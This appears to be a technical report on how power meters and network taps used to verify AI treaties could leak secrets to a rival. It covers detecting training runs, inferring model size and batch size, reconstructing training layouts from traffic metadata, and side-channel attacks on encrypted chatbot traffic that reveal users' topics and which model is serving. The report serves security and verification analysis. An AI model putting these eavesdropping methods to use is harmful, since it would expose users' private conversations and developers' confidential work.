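A facility meter may pick up some detail at frequencies above the cadence, and the range from 5 to 30 Hz is probably the most promising. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that training power can fluctuate in this range during the high-power phase. A skew of one millisecond barely affects fluctuations this slow, and the power supplies can follow much of the range. One possible cause of the fluctuations is that developers often divide each batch into smaller pieces and process them one after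 another. A rival who could count the pieces would learn something about how the developer arranges its training, but not the dimensions of the layers.

Detailed records of a whole facility's power draw are scarce. Vercellino and colleagues, for instance, measured individual jobs ten times per second and used a model to estimate what a whole facility would draw. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found that almost all simulation studies of these oscillations rely on power profiles that are either synthetic or derived from the servers' own readings.

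Even operators may not keep detailed power records of their own buildings. In Meta's cluster, the rack power supplies average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs them every few seconds. Ardestani and colleagues found this too slow to trigger their smoothing program. A treaty meter that took ten readings per second would create a more detailed record than the operator normally keeps, which the operator would then have to protect from theft.

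None of these studies recovered a model's architecture from a facility meter. That is weak evidence that it can't be done, because their aim was to protect the grid, plan power supplies or detect training. The physical argument against it is stronger, because the layers of a large model usually repeat too fast for either the power supplies or a typical facility meter to follow.

### Meters that cover fewer chips

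Protection weakens as the meter moves closer to the chips. Meta's data center has 60 main switchboards, each serving about 1,400 GPUs, and below them are panels that can supply roughly 100 each. As a share of the power measured, variations that are unrelated from chip to chip shrink to about 0.3 percent of their single-chip size for the whole site, 3 percent at a switchboard and 10 percent at a panel.

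A rival with a probe on a single chip avoids the problem of many chips' signals being added together, and one chip may be enough. Large training runs use data parallelism, in which many identical copies of the model each process a different share of the batch. If eight chips share each layer and the pipeline has 16 such groups, one copy occupies 128 chips, and a run on 16,000 chips contains 125 copies. Sixteen probes, one in each group of a single copy, would cover every layer. Because most groups hold the same repeating layers, one or two probes might be enough.

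This objection is correct, and it undermines one way an agreement might try to limit leakage, which is to put probes on only a random 1 percent of the chips. In this example, those 160 chips would almost certainly include some from every group in the pipeline, so the operator would reveal nearly as much about the architecture as if every chip had a probe. Extra probes would mainly help the rival reduce noise. Once the rival had lined up the signals from all 125 copies of a group, averaging them would reduce the noise about 11-fold.

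Rack meters pose a different risk, because a rival can compare their readings. At the start of an iteration, only the first group in the pipeline has work, and each later group has to wait for the one before it to finish its layers. If each group holds eight of the 14-millisecond layers, each starts about 0.11 seconds after the one before, and the last starts about 1.7 seconds after the first. Ten readings per second would be barely enough to see these delays in one iteration, but a run repeats the pattern thousands of times per day. The rival could sort the racks by when their power rises, count the groups, and work out how many copies of the model are running.

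In the building's total, the same delays merge into a ramp lasting about 1.7 seconds. Its length equals the number of groups multiplied by the time each one takes, and many pairs of values would give the same length. Summing the rack meters before anyone reads them would therefore hide most of the layout. Even separate rack readings might be hard to interpret, since one rack can contain servers from several groups and developers use schedules that shorten the waits. Before accepting rack meters, an operator could test the attack on its own cluster to see how much they reveal.

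An electromagnetic sensor may pick out one chip even in a crowded hall, depending on what it measures. Close to a small loop of current, the magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. Suppose a magnetic sensor is 10 centimeters from one chip's power wiring and a meter from that of 1,000 others. Each of the others then contributes a thousandth as much as the nearest chip. If their signals are unrelated, their combined signal is only about 3 percent as strong as the nearest chip's.

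Radio emissions weaken much more slowly, roughly in proportion to distance. With the same spacing, the combined signal from the other 1,000 chips would be about three times as strong as the signal from the nearest one. Metal racks and a directional antenna could change that balance in either direction, so the result depends on the hall. The eight chips in a server may also be sharing the same layers and running the same steps at nearly the same time. If so, a mixture of their signals could still reveal the architecture.

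A power meter at the building's input is usually many meters from the nearest accelerator, which is too far for a magnetic sensor hidden in the meter to single out one accelerator. The sensor could do so if the meter were attached to a server.

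## What power records show about workload type, schedule and amount of computation

A facility's power meter can reveal facts about a workload as a whole, but it can seldom pick out a model's individual layers. The type of work, such as training or inference, is the easiest to recognize. The meter also records when a training run starts, pauses and ends, although a rival often has to guess why. The amount of computation is the hardest to recover, because the same amount of energy can power very different numbers of operations.

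### Training, inference or something else

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 recordings of a single H200, of which 510 captured training, 170 inference, and 250 other work, such as sorting or plain matrix multiplication. They recorded inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 language models, which had between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters. The three kinds of training were full fine-tuning, LoRA, and gradient accumulation, in which the chip processes several small batches before updating the weights once.

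They reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which gave the share of the signal in a particular frequency range. None depended on the absolute size of the signal, so a program could not rely on one kind of work drawing more current than another. The program classified the chip's activity as AI training, AI inference or non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on models absent from its training data. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time.

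The weight update explains much of this success. During the forward and backward passes, the chip does dense arithmetic and draws a high, fairly steady current. During the update, it performs only a few operations on each weight, but it has to fetch the weight, its gradient and some running averages from memory and write new values back. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during this step, so the current dips briefly and deeply, and more of the remaining signal lies at low frequencies. Inference has no weight update, so it doesn't produce this dip. An idle chip also draws little current, but its recording consists mostly of high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 Hz.

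The length of the dip might also reveal something about the model's size. If an update moves 14 bytes per parameter, updating a model with 14 billion parameters moves 196 gigabytes to and from memory, which takes an H200 about 41 milliseconds regardless of batch size. In a large cluster, though, developers often divide the update among many chips, which could shorten the dip to less than a millisecond.

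A slower probe would have worked nearly as well. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings to about 38,000 readings per second, accuracy was still 95 percent. They also cite Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who recognized training from a chip's own telemetry at one reading per second. That telemetry includes signals besides power, such as temperature and clock speed.

The tests differed from a real inspection in two ways that could affect the results. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording might not capture one in a run with longer steps. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, which resembles the forward pass of training. That probably made training and inference harder to tell apart, but the tests don't show how the program would handle ordinary chat traffic, in which chips spend much of their time generating answers.

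A power dip of a few milliseconds is too short to see at a building's input, so Kimpson and colleagues look for the rate at which iterations repeat instead. This rate drifts, because an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow a run by tens of percent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. A test for one fixed frequency then misses the run.

Their detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow the cadence as it moves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the signal at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and compares each with the median for that frame. It then chooses one frequency per frame so as to get the highest possible score:

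$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(k_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right].$$

*N* is the number of frames, *k* is the position of the chosen frequency on the list of 23, and *L* is the logarithm of how far the signal at that frequency exceeds the median. The second sum subtracts one point for each position that the choice moves between frames. A strong signal that drifts slowly therefore gets a high score, while random peaks get a low one because jumping between them subtracts more points than it adds.

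Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 percent of five-minute records without a large training run would cause a false alarm. The detector found all unconcealed runs when the standard deviation of the drift was at most 0.4 Hz, and 96 percent when it was 1.5 Hz. A conventional fixed-frequency test found 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent at 0.4 Hz.

Even if only 1 percent of five-minute records triggered a false alarm, a compliant site would have about three false alarms a day, so a verifier would need to combine many records before accusing anyone. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this on 2,000 simulated days without a large run, three days triggered a false alarm.

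All these detection rates come from synthetic data. The simulated training follows the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, and the main run accounts for 90 percent of the simulated peak load. Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulated inference themselves and have not compared it with measurements. Real inference may be more regular. Servers that only process prompts, or that work through a large batch of requests offline, can repeat on a cycle much like training's, and so can control loops in the hardware. A detection is therefore evidence of a regular schedule, which could have causes other than training. Operators may also disguise their workloads, which can make this detector and the one for single chips less reliable.

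A rival would learn very little from one such classification. Distinguishing training, inference and other work provides at most 1.6 bits of information, and the agreement may require the operator to declare the answer anyway. A rival that could classify every rack every day would learn more, because the results would show how the developer divides its chips between training and serving customers. Neither study tested reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating answers and learning from them and so could have a recognizable rhythm of its own.

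### Starts, failures and changes of plan

The H100s that Vercellino and colleagues tested drew about 696 watts each at full load and 72.5 watts when idle. If a run on 16,384 of these chips stopped, the site's power would fall by about 10 megawatts. The table lists the events a rival would look for.

| Event | Likely trace in the power record | What a rival might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A few minutes of low, uneven power, then a regular cadence | A new run has begun |
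| Checkpoint (saving a copy of the run's progress) | A brief drop, often at regular intervals | How much work the developer is willing to lose in a failure |
| Evaluation of the unfinished model | A repeated dip or a different pattern | How often the developer tests the model |
| Failure and restart | A sudden drop, a gap, then the same cadence | How reliable the cluster is |
| Change of phase or settings | A new cadence or power level | The developer has changed the batch, the layout or the task |
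| End | A drop with no restart | The run has finished or the developer has abandoned it |

Published traces show several of these events. When Vercellino and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters, power draw rose for about three minutes while the servers loaded the model and the data. When they trained an image generator on 64 GPUs, total power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts, with the widest swings during evaluations. They released the recordings, so anyone can practice recognizing such events.

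*The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids* (2024) matched the power trace of a training run to the program's code. Power dropped periodically, probably for evaluations. But the trace looked much the same early in training, when the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) was rising, as it did later, when the rate was falling. A power record is therefore unlikely to reveal the learning-rate schedule, even though it shows the timing of the run.

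The changes are much larger in big clusters. Jensen and colleagues write that a cluster's load may drop by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second, both when an iteration ends and, less predictably, every few minutes because of checkpoints, restarts and faults. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) gives rates of tens to hundreds of megawatts per second for such events.

The best evidence from a working site comes from the utility Dominion Energy. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) analyzed grid measurements of a 100-megawatt AI training load, taken 30 times per second. The load's behavior changed abruptly every few days, and some patterns came back after days or weeks. On July 22, for example, signals at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz disappeared. The 0.4 Hz signal corresponds to a 2.5-second cycle. The 0.8 Hz signal was probably its harmonic, since any repeating pattern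 other than a sine wave also produces signals at multiples of its frequency.

Mishra and colleagues wrote a program to find such changes. It calculates a spectrum for each minute of the record, summarizes the spectra in a few numbers, and marks when those numbers shift. In three hours of data from July 2025, it marked the start and end of all five bursts of activity at 1 to 7 Hz and marked no false changes in the quiet periods between them. The researchers checked these results against the spectrum by eye, and this check confirms when the changes happened but not what caused them. They suggest grouping similar periods next. A rival could use such groups to recognize when a developer returns to an earlier configuration.

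Dominion obtained this record without a treaty, so a treaty meter would reveal more than a stolen utility record only if it covered a single hall instead of the whole site, or if the utility kept less detailed records.

A rival could learn about a cluster's reliability from interruptions visible in its power record. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, or one every 2.8 hours. If each had stopped training for ten minutes, the total loss would have been 3.2 days, or 6 percent of the period. Software handled all but three without significant manual intervention. Short gaps in the power record would suggest automatic recovery, and long ones would suggest that engineers had to step in. A developer with a similar cluster could use the figures to judge its own engineering.

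The cadence of training steps helps a rival tell a restart from a new run. If it is the same after a gap, the developer has probably resumed the same run. A different cadence could mean a new run or a change to the existing one. For example, Meta doubled the batch size for its largest Llama 3 model to 16 million tokens after about 2.9 trillion tokens of training. On the same chips, that should roughly double the length of each step, so a rival could have dated the change from the power record.

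Release dates are harder to infer, because they also depend on safety tests, marketing and competitors. Suppose a developer's last large run took 90 days and the model came out 60 days later. A rival who saw a similar run begin on January 1 could expect it to end around April 1 and the release to follow around the end of May. If the run stopped after 30 days and did not resume, the rival could infer a setback that the developer might never announce, but the developer might instead have moved the run to another site.

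A sudden fall in the power a data center draws from the grid may mean that it has switched to batteries or generators, rather than that its chips have stopped. About 3,800 megawatts of load switched in this way after a single grid fault in July 2026. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, such a switch and a fall in workload can look identical in measurements at the grid connection. In *Data Center Load Reductions*, Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues (2026) work out when these measurements can separate the two causes, and propose an estimate based on workload data for cases where they can't.

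A rival could also compare the record with public reports of grid faults. The duration may help too, because a site that switches to generators typically has to run them for 20 to 30 minutes before it reconnects. A treaty meter between the backup supply and the chips would settle the question by showing whether the chips were still drawing power. It would also give the rival a more reliable list of failed runs.

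### Why energy is a poor count of operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues describe an accelerator's power as

$$P(t) = r(t)\,F(t) + P_0(t).$$

*F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each one takes, and *P*₀ is the overhead, meaning power that the equipment draws for everything else. Over a whole period, the energy is

$$E = \bar{r}\,C + E_0,$$

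where *C* is the total number of operations, *r̄* is their average energy and *E*₀ is the energy used by the overhead. The meter measures *E*. To find *C*, the reader of the record has to know or assume the other two quantities.

The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and how far the data moves. Kimpson and colleagues measured it by having an A100 multiply matrices in five formats with six kinds of data. The table shows how much computation the chip did with 1,000 joules in four cases, counting all the energy it used while it ran. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

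| What the A100 multiplied | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Operations for 1,000 joules |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, most expensive data | 19.5 | 51 trillion |
| 16-bit numbers, most expensive data | 2.19 | 457 trillion |
| 16-bit numbers, cheapest data | 1.10 | 909 trillion |
| 8-bit integers, all zeros | 0.786 | 1,272 trillion |

The same meter reading is compatible with operation counts that differ by a factor of 25. The number format alone accounts for a factor of about 13.5. The data also matter, because multiplying zeros flips very few bits and so uses less energy. Overhead adds more uncertainty, because an idle A100 drew from 63 to 96 watts depending on what it had just run.

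Suppose a verifier trusts the meter and has confirmed the declared work and its number format. The most hidden computation that the power record could then fail to rule out is between 0.41 and 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in that format.

A more detailed power record does not automatically give a better estimate of the total amount of computation. If the energy per operation can vary freely from one moment to the next, the detailed record gives no more information about that total than the total energy does. Real chips cannot vary that freely, so careful analysis might extract somewhat more, but Kimpson and colleagues leave this to future work. For now, the case for a fast meter is much stronger for identifying the type of work than for measuring the amount.

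A rival who knows only how much energy a site used cannot tell whether the developer did a certain number of operations in a 16-bit format or considerably more in an 8-bit one. This is a realistic source of error, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely with 8-bit numbers.

But a spy, unlike a verifier, doesn't have to allow for the worst case, because an honest operator has no reason to choose formats or data that make its power record misleading. In the A100 tests, the energy per operation varied only twofold among the 16-bit cases. A spy who assumed 1.55 picojoules per operation would have been off by a factor of at most 1.4. Those cases included artificial data such as matrices full of zeros, so real training should vary less. When Kimpson and colleagues ran two versions of a language model's layer on real text, the energy per operation differed by 26 percent.

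A power record can therefore give a rival a fair estimate of what an honest operator is doing, even when it is too ambiguous to prove compliance. The estimate matters less if the operator has already declared its total computation.

### What the length of a training step reveals

A rival can avoid part of the problem with energy by counting chips and time instead of joules. A cluster of *n* chips, each with a peak rate *R* and a utilization *u*, performs *nRu* useful operations per second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, counting both passes. If a model has *P* parameters, each batch has *B* tokens, and a step lasts *t* seconds, then

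$$n\,R\,u\,t \approx 6\,P\,B.$$

The rival can estimate *n* from the site's power, look up *R* for the likely chip, assume a typical *u*, and get *t* from the cadence. These values give only the product of *P* and *B*, so a model twice as large, trained on batches half the size, would give the same result.

Llama 3 allows a historical test of this arithmetic, because Meta published the necessary figures. For much of the training of the 405-billion-parameter model, Meta used 16,384 H100s at about 41 percent utilization and batches of about 16 million tokens. Together, the chips performed about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second. Each batch required 6 × 405 billion × 16 million, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a training step should have lasted about 6 seconds. At the same rate, the reported total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 66 days and nearly a million steps. Without a power record of the run,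 we can't test whether the step time could have been recovered from meter readings.

Working backwards, a rival who measured a six-second step on this cluster would get a product of about 6.5 × 10¹⁸. These combinations all match it:

| Parameters | Tokens per batch |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 65 million |
| 200 billion | 32 million |
| 405 billion | 16 million |
| 810 billion | 8 million |
| 1.6 trillion | 4 million |

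Errors in the assumptions widen the range. If the estimated chip count could be off by 10 percent and true utilization could be anywhere from 35 to 45 percent, a rival who assumed 40 percent could be off by nearly a quarter. Step time would add very little error, because the rival could average it over thousands of steps. For a mixture-of-experts model, *P* counts only the parameters used for each token.

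A rival can learn more from the product of parameter count and batch size by combining it with other information. If an attack on a released model's API has already given a rough parameter count, the rival can divide the product by that count to estimate the batch size, which customers cannot observe. Measurements of the cluster's network might let the rival separate the two quantities even before the model is released. The rival can calculate the number of steps without this extra information, by dividing the length of the run by the length of a step.

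A six-second step repeats at 0.17 Hz, which is below the range searched by Kimpson and colleagues' detector. Steps this long are not unusual; *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* considers iterations of one to ten seconds. The detector might still respond to multiples of the step frequency, such as 0.34 or 0.51 Hz. A verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

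The same calculation gives a very rough result for the 100-megawatt load in Dominion's records. If the load consisted entirely of H100s working on one run, each using 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, there would be about 62,500 of them. At 40 percent utilization and 2.5 seconds per step, the product of parameters and tokens per batch would be about 10¹⁹, which fits a model with 640 billion parameters and batches of 16 million tokens. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. The load may have included several jobs or other chips, and the 2.5-second cycle may have been only part of a step. If a full step contained four such cycles, the product would be four times as large.

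## What network measurements show about model size and training layout

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Encryption can stop the tap's owner from reading the data, but not from recording its metadata: how many bytes passed, when, in which direction and between which machines. TLS, the usual encryption on the internet, barely changes the size of what it protects. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

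$$\text{size}(\text{encrypted}) = \text{size}(\text{original}) + C,$$

where *C* is a small constant.

Metadata is especially informative about AI training because the same exchanges recur in every iteration. *TopoOpt* (2022) examined hundreds of training jobs at Meta and found that the amount of data each server sent to each of the others stayed the same across iterations throughout each job. *MegaScale* (2024), an account of training on more than 10,000 GPUs, describes how operators rely on this regularity, treating a sudden change in the traffic pattern as a sign of a fault.

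### Taps inside the cluster and at its edge

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes three networks an AI data center may contain. The compute network connects the accelerators to one another and carries gradients and other intermediate results. The storage network connects the accelerators to files, so a tap there can show when the cluster loads a model, reads a dataset or saves a checkpoint. The frontend network connects the data center to the outside world and carries users' requests, the model's answers and engineers' commands.

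Traffic inside a training platform can be far heavier than the traffic between a serving unit and the outside. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving a language model exchanges less than 1 gigabit per second with the outside. Jiang, Ren and colleagues report in *LLMPrism* (2025) that the gradient exchange alone typically ran at 100 to 180 gigabits per second inside one training platform.

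Internet encryption often ends before the data reaches the accelerators, so an internal tap might pick up readable data. A rival with a full, readable copy of the compute or storage traffic could take the weights directly. Metadata is the main concern when the operator encrypts its internal traffic, or when the tap records only sizes and times.

### The traffic that each kind of parallelism produces

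Developers divide a large training run among chips in up to four ways, and often combine them. One of these, expert parallelism, applies only to mixture-of-experts models and puts different experts on different chips, so the numbers that represent a token have to travel to the chosen experts and back.

| Kind of parallelism | What a chip holds | What chips exchange | Traffic pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
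| Data | A copy of the model, or of one part of it | Gradients | Very large transfers, mostly near the end of each step |
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Outputs of the last layer in the group, and gradients on the way back | Many small messages of equal size between neighboring groups |
| Tensor | A slice of every layer | Partial results | Several exchanges per layer, usually within one server |
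| Expert | Some of the experts | Tokens' numbers | Many-to-many exchanges whose sizes depend on the text |

Tensor parallelism needs so much bandwidth that developers usually keep it inside a server, where a tap on the network switches can't detect its traffic. In some newer machines, such a tap would miss the traffic within a whole rack. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs with copper cables, and Cankaya explains that a simple optical splitter cannot copy their signals. Tapping them would require help from the manufacturers. *NVBleed* (2025) describes a spy program that runs on the same machine and identifies small neural networks from the delays they cause on the links between GPUs, but a treaty would be unlikely to permit such a program.

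Pipeline messages could reveal the width of the model. Each group passes on one list of *d* numbers per token, where *d* is the hidden dimension. With *m* tokens in a micro-batch (one of the smaller pieces of a batch) and *b* bytes per number, the message has a size of

$$m \times d \times b.$$

For 8,192 tokens, a hidden dimension of 16,384 and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 268 megabytes. If eight chips each send an eighth of it, the tap records eight transfers of about 34 megabytes. A rival still has to guess *m*, and guessing half the true value would double the estimate of *d*.

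### Reconstructing the layout

The best evidence that metadata reveals the layout of a training run comes from a cloud provider studying its own platform. Customers who rent the provider's GPUs don't tell it how they have arranged their training, partly to protect their secrets, which makes slow jobs hard to diagnose. Jiang and colleagues, some of whom work at Huawei Cloud, wrote a program that reconstructs the arrangement from records the network switches already keep. The records list the sender, receiver, start time, duration and size of each data flow, but not its contents.

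The program works in stages:

1. It groups GPUs that exchange data, then merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. Each resulting group is one training job.
2. For each pair of GPUs, it looks for long gaps in the traffic and uses them to separate the training steps.
3. It labels a pair as pipeline neighbors if their flows within a step usually have a single size, and otherwise as data-parallel partners.
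4. It corrects mistakes with a simple rule. If A exchanges gradients with B, and B with C, then A and C must belong to the same data-parallel group.
5. It takes the end of each burst of gradient traffic as the end of a training step.

The program found 19 jobs on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs using one minute of records, and the researchers confirmed the result with the jobs' owners. They then tested it on five 1,024-GPU jobs whose layouts they knew. It labeled 96 percent of the pairs correctly before the correction in stage 4 and all of them afterward. In another 1,024-GPU job, the reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's measurements by less than 0.3 percent.

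A treaty tap that recorded the same metadata would let a rival work out the number of copies of the model, the number of pipeline groups and the length of each step. The rival would also need to know which GPUs share a server, but an inspector who helped install the taps would probably know that.

Still, evidence from large clusters is thin. Jiang and colleagues tested jobs from a single company and did not try to estimate model size. Other work on training traffic mostly concerns federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model and send their updates over a network. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) and *FLARE* (2025) both try to identify the type of model from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. *FLINT* (2026), which uses 5G signals, found that coarse traffic statistics could not distinguish modern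 model families. This is unsurprising, since models with different designs but the same number of parameters may produce updates of the same size.

### Calculating model size from the gradient exchange

The size of the gradient exchange depends directly on the number of parameters, because every parameter has one gradient. A common way to combine gradients is a ring all-reduce. Suppose *N* workers each hold a gradient of *S* bytes, and each cuts it into *N* equal pieces. In every round, each worker passes one piece to its neighbor, which adds its own values. After *N* − 1 rounds, each worker holds one finished piece. The workers then pass the finished pieces around the ring for another *N* − 1 rounds, until everyone has all of them. Each worker sends *S*/*N* bytes per round, for a total of

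$$V = \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,S.$$

A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 bytes per gradient has *S* = 140 gigabytes. With eight workers, each sends 245 gigabytes per step. With 128 workers it sends 278 gigabytes, and the total approaches 280 as the number grows. The rival can run the calculation backward:

$$P = \frac{N\,V}{2(N-1)\,b},$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *b* is the number of bytes per gradient.

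If eight chips share one copy of the model, each exchanges gradients only for its own part and sends about 35 gigabytes per step. The rival has to add up the traffic of all eight, so it needs to know the layout, which Jiang and colleagues' program recovers. A rival who assumed that each chip held a full copy would estimate 9 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

The multiplier also depends on the developer's software. Many developers use sharding, which saves memory by splitting the optimizer's data, and sometimes the weights, among the workers. With full sharding, each worker collects the missing weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then helps combine the gradients. Each of these three operations moves about *S* bytes per worker if all the numbers use the same format. The table assumes many workers and doesn't account for splitting a copy among several chips.

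| Method | Sent per worker for 70 billion parameters | Model size implied by 280 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce, 2-byte gradients | 280 GB | 70 billion |
| Ring all-reduce, 4-byte gradients | 560 GB | 35 billion |
| Ring all-reduce, gradients compressed to 1 byte | 140 GB | 140 billion |
| Network switches add up 2-byte gradients | 140 GB | 140 billion |
| Sharded optimizer, 2-byte numbers | 280 GB | 70 billion |
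| Fully sharded, 2-byte numbers | 420 GB | 47 billion |
| Fully sharded, all transfers repeated for four micro-batches | 1,680 GB | 12 billion |

A total of 280 gigabytes could therefore come from a model with anywhere from 12 billion to 140 billion parameters. More aggressive compression widens the range. If workers send only the largest 1 percent of their gradient values, the traffic may shrink by a factor of 30 or more.

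The timing of the traffic can narrow the range. An ordinary all-reduce happens mostly during the backward pass or just after it, while fully sharded training also moves a lot of data during the forward pass. But a rival can't easily tell 1-byte gradients from 2-byte ones by their timing, so the estimate may still be off by a factor of two.

Full sharding might also reveal the model's depth, because the software usually collects the weights one layer at a time. For the smallest Llama 3 model, that would mean 32 transfers of about 436 megabytes in the forward pass, or slightly less because each worker already holds a share of the weights. A rival who could tell the transfers apart would learn the number of layers and the size of each. These figures are only calculated, not measured, and real systems start collecting one layer while still computing another, so there may be no clear gaps between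 transfers.

### Combining network and power records

A power record and the length of a training step give the product of the parameter count and the batch size, *P* × *B*, but not either number alone. The rival can estimate *P* from the gradient exchange and divide the product by it to get *B*.

Suppose a rival knows that a run uses 2,048 H100s and takes 2.07 seconds per step, and assumes a utilization of 40 percent. The cluster then performs about 1.68 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per step. At six operations per parameter per token, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in a batch is about 2.8 × 10¹⁷. If the rival infers from the network record that the model has 70 billion parameters, the batch contains about 4 million tokens.

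Overestimating the parameter count makes the batch size estimate too low, and vice versa. If the gradients actually used 4 bytes each, the model would have 35 billion parameters and the batch would have 8 million tokens. An error in utilization affects only the batch size estimate. If utilization were actually 35 percent, the estimate of 4 million tokens would be about 14 percent too high.

The batch-size estimate needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, because the gradient exchange covers all the experts, while the operations per step depend only on the parameters each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. A rival who divided the operations per step by the total parameter count would underestimate the batch size by a factor of 18. With a separate estimate of the batch size, the rival could work out what fraction of the model each token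 uses, which is a more interesting design choice than the total.

The rival could also misjudge how long a training step takes. Some training methods let each copy of the model run for, say, 100 steps before exchanging results. The exchange would still reveal the model's size, but a rival who mistook the time between exchanges for the length of one step would estimate a batch size 100 times too large.

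If these problems don't arise, the parameter count could be much more accurate than the estimates Ellis and colleagues got through an API, and the method would also work on unreleased models. Once the rival knows the batch size, it can multiply that by the number of steps to get the total amount of training data.

### What crosses the facility's edge

A tap at the edge of a building does not capture the gradient exchange if the whole run takes place inside. If a developer trains across two sites, the exchange must cross the edge of both. With one copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at each site, the all-reduce formula gives 140 gigabytes in each direction per exchange.

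Copies of the model can also reveal its size. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes. A training checkpoint usually also includes the optimizer's data, and might need 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 gigabytes. The rival might mistake that checkpoint for the finished weights of a model with 490 billion parameters. The pattern of transfers can help distinguish the two, because a developer may send finished weights to many serving sites within a few days but has less reason to do that with a training checkpoint.

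Incoming datasets are harder to interpret. Their volume is a weak guide to what went into a model, because a company may transfer the same data repeatedly or never use it. At about 4.5 characters per token, 15 trillion tokens of English text take up roughly 68 terabytes, or considerably less after compression. A link of 10 gigabits per second would take 15 hours to deliver the uncompressed text. An inflow of many petabytes would suggest images or video.

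Traffic to users reveals how much business the data center does. In the streaming format that OpenAI's API uses, each token is sent in a wrapper of standard text, and Cankaya assumes that the token and wrapper together take up 250 bytes. A unit of 256 H100s that generates 385,000 tokens per second therefore sends out 0.77 gigabits per second. A rival who measured that rate all day could infer that the unit had generated about 33 billion tokens. At a price of $2 per million tokens, that output would bring in about $67,000.

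This estimate depends on how many tokens the provider puts in each message. McDonald and Bar Or found about one token per message for many services, 4 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, 18 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 55 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Anyone, including a rival, can find this number by becoming a customer and examining the replies.

### Attacks on encrypted conversations

An edge tap could also expose what users talk about. Many services stream an answer as the model generates it, so the sizes of the encrypted packets follow the lengths of successive words.

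McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could detect a sensitive topic from the sizes and times of encrypted replies. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial language models. For comparison, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained programs on the recorded sizes and times to recognize the money-laundering question, including versions the programs had not seen.

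For 17 of the 28 models, the researchers project that an attacker could find 5 to 20 percent of conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. In a million conversations, the attacker would find 5 to 20 of the 100 about money laundering. The researchers extrapolated from a much smaller test set, so the true rate of false alarms could be higher. They also tested only one topic.

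After McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to each message to disguise its length. On OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent, where 100 percent means perfect detection. Sending five tokens at a time lowered that model's score by only 3.5 points, though it removed most of the risk for most other models in that test. Injecting fake packets lowered the score by 4.8 points and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

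Other attacks are designed to recover more than the topic. *NetEcho* (2025) aims to reconstruct whole conversations from encrypted traffic, and *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) examines what AI agents' traffic reveals about their users.

None of this reveals a model's architecture. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) came closest in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models, 100 times each, and trained a program to identify the model from encrypted packets alone. The program was right 97.7 percent of the time, and 92 percent of the time with 20 candidates.

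This is closed-set identification, and the program recognizes a model partly by its writing style. It easily told apart two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter base but given different further training. Most of its mistakes came from confusing a Phi model with a Llama model, although their architectures differ. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the traffic identifies the whole serving system rather than the architecture. A rival could use such a method to notice that a provider had quietly replaced one model with another, but not to work out how the new one was built.

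The same study used the traffic from replies to sort users' requests into six kinds of task, and was right in 67 percent of cases, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A treaty tap at the edge would therefore threaten users' privacy more than the secrecy of the model's design.

### Recording hashes instead of traffic

Under some recent proposals, taps would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, not the traffic itself. A hash is a short code, typically 256 bits long, that a computer calculates from data of any length. A tiny change in the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody can calculate the data from the hash. The verifier can store the hashes and later ask the operator to produce the data behind any of them.

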